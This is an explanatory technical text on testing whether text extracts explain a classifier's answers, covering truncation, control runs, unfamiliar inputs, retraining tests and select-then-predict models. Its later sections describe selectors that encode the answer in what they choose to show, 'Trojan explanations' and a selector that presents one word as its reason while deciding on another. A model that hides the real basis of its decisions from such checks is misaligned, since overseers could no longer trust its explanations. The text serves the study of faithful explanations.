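By default, Laya takes the question, the options and the document as one sequence of at most 512 tokens. If the document is too long, Laya cuts off the end, and its answer doesn't indicate this. The five questions that Khan and T used left between 444 and 485 tokens for the document.

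They took 177 short texts, such as a customer's comment or a fault report, and placed each one at a chosen point in a longer document of unrelated text. The questions were about sentiment, hardware failure, urgency, topic, which department should deal with a message, and whether a customer was likely to leave. Because they knew where the relevant text was, they could compare cases where Laya had read it with cases where it had not. They tested the released model and two versions they had fine-tuned, with 93,275 scored requests in all.

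When the relevant text lay beyond the cut, the released model was right 26.4% of the time. Guessing at random would have given 27.0%, and always choosing each question's most common label would have given 35.6%.

The wrong answers followed a pattern. Khan and T also gave Laya documents that contained only irrelevant office notices. For each question, Laya usually chose the same option.

| Question | Share of documents given the most frequent answer | Accuracy |
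|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.7% | 25% |
| Hardware failure | 98.1% | 25% |
| Urgency | 71.3% | 39% |
| Topic | 74.1% | 3% |
| Department or likely to leave | 91.9% | 42% |

If Laya's original answer was its default for that question, irrelevant chips would probably pass the evidence-only test. If the original answer was something else and the chips fail, the new answer may just be that default. Defaults differ between questions and between versions of the model, so a tester has to measure the default for each question and version.

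Laya's confidence was no lower on average when the relevant text was missing. The top option had an average probability of 0.57 whether or not Laya had received that text. Khan and T also calculated that a random request with missing evidence would have lower confidence than a random request with visible evidence 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss. This is because Laya calculates its probabilities only from the text it receives, and nothing in that text shows that something is missing.

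Accepting only confident answers didn't help either. At a threshold of 0.9, the released model's answers passed for 17.3% of requests with missing evidence and 15.4% of those with visible evidence. Of the accepted answers with missing evidence, 70.6% were wrong. The version fine-tuned on long documents was more confident overall, and 59% of its answers passed the threshold when the evidence was missing. About 65% of those were wrong, compared with 18% of the accepted answers when the evidence was visible. A high probability in an evidence-only run is therefore weak support for the chips unless the blank document gives a much lower probability.

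Khan and T also found that putting filler before the relevant text lowers Laya's accuracy. They used documents of 1,800 tokens and enlarged Laya's window to fit them. When the relevant text came first, accuracy was 60.5%. When they moved 100 tokens of office notices in front of it, keeping the document the same length, accuracy fell to 38.4%. The version fine-tuned on long documents fell only from 84.2% to 74.0%, so the size of the effect depends on training.

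In another experiment, they compared the relevant text on its own with the same text among 800 tokens of filler. The released model was 79% accurate on the relevant text alone. Its accuracy fell to 57% when the filler was encyclopedia sentences, 52% when it was office notices, and 42% when it was texts from the other tasks. With office notices, at least 27 in every 100 answers must have changed. If a tester replaced unselected text with this filler, good chips could fail the test because of the filler.

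The same result affects tests that delete text. Suppose a document consists mostly of office notices, and a chip shows the one relevant sentence. Laya may answer wrongly on the full document but correctly on the chip. The chip then fails the test, and the failure shows that the original answer depended on the surrounding notices as well as the sentence.

Khan and T used artificially constructed documents, labels written by a language model, and at most 36 texts per task. They measured accuracy against those labels rather than agreement with an earlier answer, so their figures are not pass rates for the evidence-only test. The exact losses may not apply to real documents or other models, but there too, anything beyond the cut cannot affect the answer.

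A tester should check which part of the document the model read in the first run. If Laya read only the first 485 tokens, a chip from token 700 cannot have contributed to the original answer. In the evidence-only run, however, Laya reads that sentence for the first time, and its answer may still match the original. Deletion can cause a similar mistake, because removing a sentence near the start moves later text into the window. Laya reports how many tokens of the document it kept, so software can reject any chip from beyond that point.

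### Controls that give a pass some meaning

A pass is informative only if a worse set of sentences would have failed. Running the model on a blank document partly tests this, but any text may change the model's answer from its default. Testing whether these particular sentences matter requires more runs.

It is useful to compare the chips with random sentences from the same document, as Shen did for quotations. Nine of the ten possible sentence pairs from the support ticket, including the chips s2 and s3, keep the label "urgent", and only s1 with s5 does not. The label alone therefore doesn't show that the chips are better than a random pair. Sufficiency is a more demanding test. It averages 0.223 across the ten pairs, and only s2 with s3 and s3 with s4 reach zero, so the chips are much better than a random choice by this measure.

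The random sentences should have about the same number of words as the chips, since longer text is more likely to contain something relevant. The tester should also remove the rest of the text in the same way for both, and repeat the random selection several times. DeYoung and colleagues averaged ten random rankings when they tested the words chosen by three methods. The table gives their average sufficiency scores, where lower is better.

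| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.330 | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.081 | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.224 | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 |
| e-SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 0.487 | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 |
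| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.031 | −0.154 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −0.026 | −0.023 | −0.138 | −0.128 |

These scores are easy to misread without the random column. Attention scores about the same on film reviews (0.097) and fact-checking (0.122), which is far better than random words on film reviews but no better on fact-checking. On the medical trials, even random words score slightly below zero, which would normally suggest excellent evidence. But the model's F1 score (a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1) on that task was only 0.429, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that the differences between methods tend to be small when a model performs poorly.

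A tester can also try the sentences that the method ranked lowest. If they preserve the answer as well as the chips do, the test doesn't support the ranking. With Shapley values, the two lowest-ranked sentences on the ticket are s1 and s5, which give a probability of 0.269 and, as expected, don't keep the label. With leave-one-out, s1, s2, s4 and s5 all score zero, so the tester might pick s2 and s4. They give 0.731 and keep the label, which shows that leave-one-out missed the payout failure.

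The last control is to run the model on the complement, the document without the chips, which is also the run used to compute comprehensiveness. When we remove s2 and s3 from the support ticket, the model still labels it "urgent", with probability 0.731, because of s4. If we remove s4 as well, the probability falls to 0.269, the same as for a blank ticket, and normalised comprehensiveness rises from 0.324 to 1.

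If the model keeps its original answer on the complement (the text outside the chips), a run on a blank document is needed to help show why. If the blank document also gives that answer, the model may not have needed the text at all. If the blank document changes the answer, something outside the chips is also enough to produce the original one. The evidence-only run would not reveal either case.

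The complement also has a practical advantage. With two chips from a 36-sentence document, it keeps 34 sentences and reads much like the original, so a changed answer is more likely due to the missing evidence than to the strangeness of the shortened text. A change in the evidence-only run is harder to interpret because the input is just two sentences.

The full document, the chips, ten random selections and these controls take 15 runs in total. At Jev's launch price, those runs would cost at most about 0.03 cents for a 500-token ticket.

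## Shortened inputs unlike the training data

In an evidence-only test, the second run uses a text that nobody wrote. Researchers have long objected that a model may treat such a text as something strange, in which case its answer reveals little about how it handled the original. The objection runs as follows:

1. Developers train the classifier on whole documents.
2. A few sentences taken out of a document are a different kind of input. Researchers call an input unlike the training data "out-of-distribution".
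3. Training corrects a model's answers only on inputs like those in the training data. Its answers elsewhere depend partly on accidents, such as the random numbers it started from.
4. When the model's answer to the chips matches or differs from its original answer, the cause may therefore be one of these accidents instead of the evidence.

The support ticket example shows that this can produce both false fails and false passes. Suppose every ticket in the toy classifier's training data had at least three sentences, and the classifier adds a number w to z whenever a ticket has fewer. Training never corrects w, so two copies of the classifier can have different values of w and still agree on every training ticket.

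In one copy, w is −4. The chips s2 (the failed payout) and s3 (the Friday deadline) give z = 3 − 4 = −1 and a probability of 0.269, so they fail the test, although they are enough to explain the original answer. In the other copy, w is +2. The irrelevant sentences s1 and s5 give z = −1 + 2 = 1 and a probability of 0.731, so they pass.

Running random sentences and a blank ticket as controls would catch both mistakes. Every pair of random sentences fails when w is −4, while every pair and the blank ticket pass when w is +2. These controls work only because w is the same for all short inputs. In a real network, the accidental effect of shortening an input may depend on which words are left, and then random sentences don't reliably show how the model responds to the chips.

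### Questions reduced to one word

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) showed that a real model can keep its answer after the text stops making sense. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly removes the least important word for as long as the model's answer stays the same. In one example, a model was given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" It gave the correct answer with probability 0.78. When the question was reduced to the word "did", it gave the same answer with probability 0.91.

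The experiments covered questions about paragraphs, questions about images, and pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one follows from the other. After reduction, the average question or sentence was about two words long. Feng and colleagues gave people 200 examples from each task. On questions about paragraphs, people scored 81 out of 100 with the original questions and 32 with the reduced ones. On questions about images, they scored 76 and 41. The models' answers stayed the same because the method rejects any removal that changes them.

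Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. The models' training had rewarded confident answers and had never taught them to be unsure about nonsense.

These results are a warning about false passes, but Feng and colleagues shortened the question and kept the whole paragraph, whereas a test of chips shortens the paragraph and keeps the whole question. The word "did" may have been enough because the model tended to give the same answer for that paragraph whatever the question was. Running the model with an empty question would have shown whether this was the case.

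Another of their examples suggests that a strange reduced input can reveal something true about how the model handled the original. A paragraph said where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, had practiced, and the question asked about the Broncos. The method removed the word "Broncos" first. The question no longer specified a team, but the model's confidence stayed near 0.9. Feng and colleagues call this a failure of the model, since it had given the team's name little importance even in the complete question.

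They also tried to fix this by training the models further to give the right answers on ordinary inputs and to spread their probability evenly over the possible answers on reduced ones. Accuracy on ordinary inputs hardly changed, and the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The models became less confident when given nonsense, but this training doesn't teach them what to answer when a short extract contains good evidence.

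### Retraining on the damaged inputs

Unfamiliar inputs can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this with ResNet-50, an image classifier that was 76.7% accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new copies of the network on images damaged in the same way, and these were 63.5% accurate. The remaining pixels still held a lot of information, so most of the original network's drop in accuracy seems to have come from the unfamiliar look of the images.

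Hooker and colleagues turned this into a method for judging explanations, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share, such as 10% or 50%, with an uninformative value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the changed images, and repeat the training five times.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of networks trained after the same share of random pixels was replaced.

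A good ranking should make accuracy fall faster than random removal does. Several popular methods, including plain gradients, did no better than random.

An experiment on artificial data showed why retraining can matter. Only 4 of 16 input numbers carried information, and Hooker and colleagues tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless numbers, which would have made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until they had removed 75% of the inputs and began removing the informative ones.

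ROAR's weakness is that it replaces the model whose answer we wanted to explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls even after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the inputs may have been useless, or something else in the image may have carried the same information.

*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) adapts ROAR to text and deals with this repetition. Its version, Recursive ROAR, masks the top-ranked 10% of words, retrains the model, ranks the remaining words again, and continues. Suppose a method ranks s2 first in a support ticket. Once s2 is gone, a retrained classifier can still learn about the payout from s4, so ordinary ROAR may find no drop in performance. Recursive ROAR scores the shortened ticket again, and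 the leave-one-out score of s4 rises from zero to 0.222, so s4 can be removed as well.

They tested four ways of ranking words on eight datasets with two kinds of model. A score of 0% means a ranking is no better than random, and higher scores are better. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients over many steps, scored 57% with RoBERTa on pairs of sentences and −14% with an older kind of network on the same task. It scored −28% with RoBERTa on a set of artificial stories. So a developer can't assume that a method that does well on a published benchmark will do well on support tickets.

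Retraining is a poor fit for evidence chips. The developer would have to choose chips for every training document and train many new classifiers, and the result would describe the method's average performance instead of one user's chips. Madsen and colleagues state that Recursive ROAR can't evaluate a specific trained model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in retraining scores, related to how blurry an image explanation is.

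### Explanations that depend on the random seed

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) questioned Hooker and colleagues' reasoning. If a model becomes less confident after a tester removes some words, the removal caused the drop, because nothing else changed. Asking what would have happened if the shortened text had been familiar means asking about a different model with different training. On this view, an evidence-only result is always a true fact about the model.

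Hase and colleagues object to how people interpret that fact. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on unfamiliar inputs it also reflects the random starting point, the order of the training data and the developer's technical settings. They call such an explanation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg, because it doesn't communicate what people think it does.

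Their example is a model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a tester replaces it with a mask token and compares the two outputs. No training example contained the mask token, so the model never learned what to answer for it. Every word's measured importance then depends partly on an arbitrary number, much like w in the toy classifier.

Hase and colleagues address this problem by also training on shortened inputs, which they call counterfactual training. For every text in a batch, they add a second copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 percentage points but raised accuracy on shortened texts by up to 22.9 points.

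This training also makes the evidence-only run easier to interpret. A sentence like "Thank you for your help" appears in both urgent and non-urgent tickets. A model that has often seen it alone, with both labels, should learn to give it a probability of being urgent that roughly matches the overall share of urgent tickets. The model's probability on a set of chips is then an estimate of the answer based on those sentences alone.

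Hase and colleagues developed parallel local search to find explanations for both kinds of model. The search starts from ten random sets of words, tries similar sets, and moves to a new one whenever the score improves. It can run the model about 1,000 times per explanation. The table shows the average scores of the sets it found, on the same scale as before. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

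| Dataset | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, counterfactual training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.017 | 0.142 | 0.880 | 0.862 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −0.012 | −0.035 | 0.728 | 0.478 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | −0.208 | −0.203 | 0.563 | 0.387 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | −0.020 | −0.037 | 0.377 | 0.241 |
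| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −0.102 | −0.098 | 0.400 | 0.270 |

On sentence pairs, the search found words that seemed to preserve an ordinary model's answer perfectly, but it couldn't do this for models trained on fragments. Hase and colleagues explain that when shortened inputs are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find some set of words that pushes its confidence to an extreme. This is a particular concern for chips chosen by a search, which may select words that pass the test only by accident.

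On the four datasets with longer documents, which are closer to the usual setting for chips, sufficiency barely changed but comprehensiveness fell by about a third. The drop is surprising because the inputs for comprehensiveness kept between 50% and 95% of the words and should have looked more natural than the evidence alone. Training on fragments may teach a model to use whatever evidence remains, but the comparison can't separate that from the effect of unfamiliar input because the two columns describe different models. The search also removed scattered words, and removing whole sentences may do less damage. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that running the classifier on the document without its chips avoids the problem of unfamiliar input.

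### Preparing a model for the test before deployment

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) developed a similar remedy in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* and checked more carefully whether it worked. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on 16 datasets. In each batch, they left half of the texts complete and, in each of the others, replaced a random share of the words, between 0% and 100%, with the mask token. They call the result a "faithfulness measurable model" because its developer can test explanations by masking words without training another model.

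One check used texts in which every word was masked. On these, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common category. RoBERTa did worse after ordinary fine-tuning, so its output on a fully masked text would have misled a tester who used it as a neutral baseline. After masked fine-tuning, it did about as well as always guessing the most common category, and its accuracy on complete texts did not fall.

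Another check used a statistical test to compare the model's internal activity on texts masked according to an explanation with its activity on held-out texts masked at random. Only the models with masked fine-tuning consistently showed no detectable difference. Madsen and colleagues point out that passing such a test doesn't prove there is no problem.

Methods that score words by masking them then did best. For film-review sentences, Madsen and colleagues measured how much faster accuracy fell when they masked top-ranked words than when they masked random ones. Leave-one-out scored 52% and a search scored 56%, compared with 12% for gradients. Part of the gap between leave-one-out and gradients arises because this version of leave-one-out separates words that support the prediction from words that count against it, which the gradient method can't do. They did not compare these results with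 an ordinary RoBERTa, because the measurement would not have been valid for that model.

In his doctoral thesis, *New Faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, Madsen (2024) concludes from this work that whether an explanation method is faithful normally depends on the model and the task, but that a small change to training can make the same methods consistently faithful.

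Developers who control their own training can include partial texts from the start and explain the same model that customers use. For chips, they should probably drop whole sentences instead of random words, since the test also drops whole sentences. Hase and colleagues found that counterfactual training also worked when they deleted words outright, so a mask token isn't essential. The main drawback is training time, since masked fine-tuning takes up to about twice as many passes through the data.

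If a company fine-tunes its classifier on partial tickets and then tests the chips on the new version, the results apply to that version, not the one already in use. *F-Fidelity* (2024), which uses fine-tuning to make tests on shortened inputs more reliable, has the same limitation unless the company also deploys the fine-tuned model. Jev customers can't fine-tune the model at all, because TypeSafe keeps its weights private.

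A tester who can't change the model can try to make the altered text look more natural. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) has a second language model write realistic edits instead of deleting words. For the support ticket, it might change "My payout failed this morning" to "My payout arrived this morning". The result reads like a real ticket, but the edit adds a fact as well as removing one. If the answer changes to "not urgent", the tester can't tell whether it changed because the failed payout was removed or because the successful one was added.

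### Fragments that look meaningless but carry information

Some researchers see a model's confidence on tiny fragments as evidence about its normal behavior. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used the search method that finds sufficient input subsets to keep 5% of the pixels in small photographs from ten categories. Four participants classified an average of 19% of these reduced images correctly, compared with about 94% for people who see complete images.

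Carter and colleagues trained new networks on these fragments alone to test whether the original networks' confidence on them was only an accident. If it was, the fragments should contain little that another network could learn. The table shows the results for one of their three network designs.

| Images used for training | Images used for testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 92.5% |
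| Complete | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Complete | Random 5% of pixels | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 92.5% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 50.3% |

The new networks did as well on fragments of unseen photographs as ordinary networks did on complete ones. Carter and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain real statistical patterns that mean nothing to people. They call it "overinterpretation" when a model finds strong evidence in such patterns. In one larger photograph labeled "pizza", the sufficient pixels lay mostly on the plate and the table.

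Real patterns like these weaken the argument based on how unusual the shortened inputs are. If urgent tickets in the training data nearly always ended with "Thank you for your help", a classifier could have learned to use that sentence. A pass on the evidence-only test would then correctly show that the classifier relies on a poor indicator of urgency.

The experiment still doesn't remove the objection. The search chose the pixels using the original network's prediction, so their positions may have given the new networks extra clues about the category. The fragments also worked badly for other networks trained on complete images. One network classified its own fragments with 94.8% accuracy, but a second network with the same design and training data classified them with only 25.8% accuracy. The patterns may be real, but which of them a network responds to depends heavily on its random starting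 point, as Hase and colleagues would expect.

Randomly removing pixels during training and testing helped here too. When Carter and colleagues removed 20% of them, accuracy on blurred or otherwise corrupted images rose from 69.4% to 75.5%, though accuracy on complete test images fell by 1.5 points. The networks also needed larger fragments to make confident predictions, so they relied less on tiny patterns.

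### Large language models and decision models

Most of this work used image classifiers and small text models. Large language models are trained on texts of many lengths, so a two-sentence input should differ less from their training data. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) found that, across several languages and model sizes, these models mostly need only a short stretch of nearby text to predict the next word. Predicting a word is an easier test than classifying a document, but the finding makes it unlikely that inputs differ from the training data just because they are short.

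*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) provides better evidence. It tested two ways of cutting long texts to a quarter of their length. On one task with texts of about 32,000 tokens, Anthropic's Opus was 95–100% accurate with the full text. Accuracy fell to 30% when the cut ignored the content, because it often removed the fact that the model needed. When the cut kept the needed facts and removed only distracting text, accuracy stayed at 95%. Shortening therefore did no harm here as long as the evidence was kept, but the shortened texts were still about 8,000 tokens long, and chips often keep far less.

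In some of the other tasks, removing the distracting text raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. The long original may be the harder input for current models. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) kept the relevant evidence and added increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Accuracy dropped substantially on questions that require combining several facts, but stayed fairly stable on questions with a single short answer in the text. In such cases, as with Laya, good chips can fail the test because the model answers better without the rest of the document.

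High average accuracy can hide such changes. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) added 10 to 10,000 tokens of irrelevant invented words to questions and found that individual answers changed in both directions while overall accuracy changed little. Longer additions generally caused more instability. More natural kinds of irrelevant text also changed answers, although not always to the same questions. We should therefore expect a few failures among many sets of chips, even if the chips are good.

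*From Plausible to Actionable* warns that unnatural text may also make language models that write text refuse to answer, which a tester could mistake for evidence that the missing words mattered. A decision model can't refuse unless one of its options allows it, so its reaction to an odd input is harder to notice.

Short inputs are normal for decision models. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tested Jev on 37 datasets and found it accurate and well calibrated on many short, well-defined decisions, such as identifying the sentiment or topic of a text. The documents that Cheng and colleagues used to train Jevidence averaged only about eight units. Both findings make it less likely that a faithful explanation would fail the test just because the shortened input is short, though a complete short message differs from two sentences cut out of a longer one.

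False passes remain a problem. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), decision models do best when the text they receive is enough to determine the answer, but both Jev's and Laya's confidence can stay high when the text contains nothing relevant.

*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) notes that Jev's training data is not public either, so customers can't find out from TypeSafe how unusual a set of chips is for Jev. They can test whether Jev handles real two-sentence tickets with known answers as well as longer ones. They can also shorten a ticket one sentence at a time. In the copy of the toy classifier with w at −4, removing s5 and then s1 leaves the probability at 0.953. Removing s4 as well lowers it to 0.269, although s2 still reports the failed payout. If the probability falls this suddenly at two sentences whichever ones are left, the likely cause is the length, and the customer can repeat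 the test with three chips.

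## Selections that give away the answer

Training a classifier on shortened texts makes its answers to chips easier to interpret. Some researchers have gone further and built models that always predict from a shortened text. These select-then-predict models have two parts. A selector reads the full text and picks some of it, and a predictor gives the answer from the picked text alone:

answer = predictor(selector(full text))

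*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the two best-known versions. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained both parts together, while FRESH (Jain et al., 2020) trains them one after the other. Researchers have called the explanations "faithful by construction" because the predictor provably receives only the selected text. The evidence-only test is uninformative here because running the predictor on the selected text again just repeats the original computation.

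The weakness is that the selector processes the whole input, so it can determine the answer and signal it through its choice of what to show. Suppose a selector shows s1 ("I have been a customer for six years") whenever a ticket is urgent and s5 ("Thank you for your help") whenever it is not. A predictor trained alongside it can learn that s1 means "urgent". The model would then classify every ticket correctly, although neither sentence has anything to do with urgency. Researchers call this encoding, or label leakage.

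### Codes and hidden decisions

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way its readers wouldn't expect. The position, length or punctuation of the selected text can stand for a category, for example with commas for one category and full stops for another. A selector can also signal a category by leaving out everything that would support the others.

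To see whether real selections carried such signals, they trained a new classifier to predict the original model's answers from only the positions of the selected words. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, it was right 69.1% of the time for the 2016 design and 54.2% for FRESH. On news articles in four categories, where guessing gives 25%, it was right 41.4% and 35.4% of the time, respectively.

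Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this doesn't prove the predictors used the positions. The pattern could also come from the reviews themselves. If hostile reviewers tend to give their verdict in the first line, a selector that picks words only for the evidence they contain will pick earlier words in hostile reviews.

They also describe a "dominant selector", which classifies the text using one feature but presents a different one as evidence. Their invented example is the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned that "Iran" often appears in negative reviews, so it classifies this one as negative. But people rarely give that word as a reason, and the selector was rewarded in training for imitating people's reasons, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". A reader would think the model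 had misjudged a mild complaint, when the classification was based on the word "Iran".

### A fact-checker that never shows the claim

Joint training makes codes easier to learn, because the predictor can adapt to whatever the selector does. Yu and colleagues described this problem in 2019, and Holvoet set out to demonstrate it in a 2025 master's thesis at TU Delft, *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*.

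The task was to decide whether a Wikipedia text supports or refutes a claim, which is impossible without knowing the claim. Holvoet trained select-then-predict models that could keep only 10% or 20% of the input, and penalized them for selecting any word of the claim. The best models selected no words from the claim but still classified 80% and 78% of the test examples correctly. A model trained on the complete Wikipedia texts without the claims reached only 56%.

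Holvoet concludes that the selector had encoded the label, but could not find the code. One published example suggests that the selector may instead pick words that match the claim. For the claim "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", it picked "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the Wikipedia text. The predictor could then roughly infer the claim from the selected words, without a code for the label. In both cases, the choice of words gives the predictor information that the same words would not carry if picked at random.

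The thesis also proposes a measure:

degree of unfaithfulness = accuracy of the model's own predictor − accuracy of an independent predictor on the same selections

The independent predictor was trained on full texts, without the selector. On validation data, it was 49% accurate, while the models' own predictors were 82% accurate. Some of this 33-point difference may arise because the independent predictor was not trained on fragments. The comparison with the model that was never given the claims is better evidence, because that model was tested on the kind of input it had been trained on.

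Some models behaved this way without the penalty. Across 14 training runs that differed in random seed and in how much text they kept, the selected share of the claim ranged from 2% to 94%. Some models that selected only 2–4% of the claim still reached about 85% accuracy on validation data. So a developer can't tell from the design alone whether a select-then-predict model will give honest explanations.

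Holvoet reduced the problem by training the model's predictor to give outputs close to the independent predictor's. The average degree of unfaithfulness fell from 0.21 to 0.08 for models that kept 10% of the text, and from 0.11 to 0.03 for those that kept 20%. Some improvement was to be expected, because the training minimized almost the same difference that the measure is based on. Holvoet tested only one select-then-predict design in the thesis.

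### A formal definition of encoding

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that joint training with a penalty on longer selections can favor encoding. If the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are categories, the best solution under that training selects at most one feature per example. The selector's choice of feature is then enough to identify the category.

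When a selector and predictor are trained together, the selector can learn to signal the answer through its choice of pixels. L2X, which is trained this way, classified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy when its predictor received only one pixel per image. Jethani and colleagues then gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, an evaluation model trained on randomly chosen parts of images, which had no chance to learn L2X's signals. EVAL-X was 11.4% accurate, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

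Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turned the idea into a definition. Let v be a set of positions in the text, x_v the text at those positions, and E_v a variable that is 1 if the selector picks exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. A selector encodes if, for some selections that it actually makes,

P(y | x_v = a, E_v = 1) ≠ P(y | x_v = a)

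where a is the text shown and y is the label. To explain a model, y should be the model's answer instead of the correct one. The right-hand side is the best prediction from the shown text alone. The left-hand side is the best prediction by someone who also knows that the selector chose to show it. If the two differ, the choice itself carries information about the answer.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, use a stricter standard, under which the choice of which text to show must reveal nothing about the label or the text left out. They prove that a selector meets this standard if and only if the probability of each selection depends only on the text it shows. Four established methods failed a test on artificial data because they all predicted better than is possible without leakage.

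Most ways of choosing chips fail this standard too. Leave-one-out, for example, may give s2 (the failed payout) a score of zero because s4 mentions the same error, so whether s2 appears as a chip depends on a sentence the user may not see. This leakage isn't always misleading, so the standard is more useful for designing a selector than for rejecting a particular set of chips.

Oosterhuis and colleagues propose a method, SUWR, that does meet it. SUWR reveals the input in steps, choosing each part based only on what it has already revealed. The first choice therefore can't depend on the content of the particular text. That may suit a form whose first field is always the most informative, but it is awkward for support tickets, where the important sentence can be anywhere.

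### The missing sentence that decides between two reports

Encoding doesn't require irrelevant chips. Suppose a ticket contains these three sentences:

- c: "Only the first report below is valid."
- r1: "Report 1: the payout failed."
- r2: "Report 2: the payout arrived."

The question is whether the payout failed. Suppose across many such tickets, c names the first or second report equally often, and each report is equally likely to say "failed" or "arrived", whatever the other sentences say. The classifier has learned this perfectly and gives the right probabilities for partial texts. On the full ticket, it gives "failed" probability 1.

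A selector reads c and then shows the classifier only the valid report, r1, which is "failed". Without c, the classifier has no information about which report is valid. There is a 50% chance that r1 is valid, and if it isn't, there is still a 50% chance that the other report is also "failed". The probability of "failed" is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the label stays the same and the chip passes.

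Someone who knew that this selector always shows the valid report would give "failed" a probability of 1 instead of 0.75, so the selector encodes under Puli and colleagues' definition. But users see only "Report 1: the payout failed." They don't learn that another report contradicts it, or that the classifier was given a one-sentence instruction to ignore that other report. If a clerk had entered the instruction by mistake, users would have no reason to check it.

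Jethani and colleagues call inputs like c "control flow" features because they determine which other inputs matter. In their medical example, a blood test for heart injury determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more useful for predicting a patient's survival. They prove that joint training with a length penalty favors leaving such features out, since the choice of what to show already reveals them.

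Most of the usual controls don't expose the problem either. The table gives the classifier's output for different parts of the ticket.

| Text shown | P(failed) |
|---|---|
| Full ticket | 1 |
| r1, the chip | 0.75 |
| c only | 0.5 |
| r2 only | 0.25 |
| c and r2, the ticket without the chip | 0.5 |
| r1 and r2, the ticket without c | 0.5 |
| Blank | 0.5 |

The chip preserves the answer better than either of the other sentences, and removing it lowers the probability to the blank level, so it looks excellent by these measures. One warning sign is that the probability falls from 1 to 0.75 when the classifier is given only the chip. The leave-one-out result is a clearer sign, because deleting c lowers the probability by 0.5, as much as deleting r1 does. A tester who runs leave-one-out on the sentences outside the chips would therefore find the missing sentence.

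### Which evaluation scores detect encoding

Puli and colleagues distinguish weak from strong detection. A score detects encoding weakly if only selectors that don't encode can achieve the best possible score. It detects encoding strongly if every selector that doesn't encode scores higher than every selector that does.

ROAR, the test that removes the selected features and retrains the model, does neither. In the example, removing the valid report leaves c and the other report, which together carry no information about the right answer. A retrained model can do no better than chance, so ROAR gives the selector a perfect score. The three-player method that Yu and colleagues proposed against encoding has the same flaw. It trains an extra predictor on the unselected text and rewards the selector for making that predictor fail, which the selector already does here.

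Retraining on the selected text has the opposite problem, because a new model that learns to handle the shortened inputs can also learn the selector's code. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* also cites earlier work showing that information can leak through the shape of the removed area. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still ranks retraining among the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

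EVAL-X avoids this by training its evaluation model on random selections. Its score is the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the right answer, so higher is better and zero is perfect. Puli and colleagues prove that it detects encoding weakly but not strongly. They therefore propose STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · (information about the answer in the choice itself)

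The information term is a conditional mutual information, which is zero if a selector doesn't encode. Puli and colleagues prove that the score detects encoding strongly when α is large enough, and they set α to 20 in their experiments. The table applies both scores to the two-report example.

| What the selector shows | EVAL-X | Information in the choice | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c and the valid report | 0 | 0 | 0 |
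| The valid report only | −0.29 | 0.22 | −4.60 |
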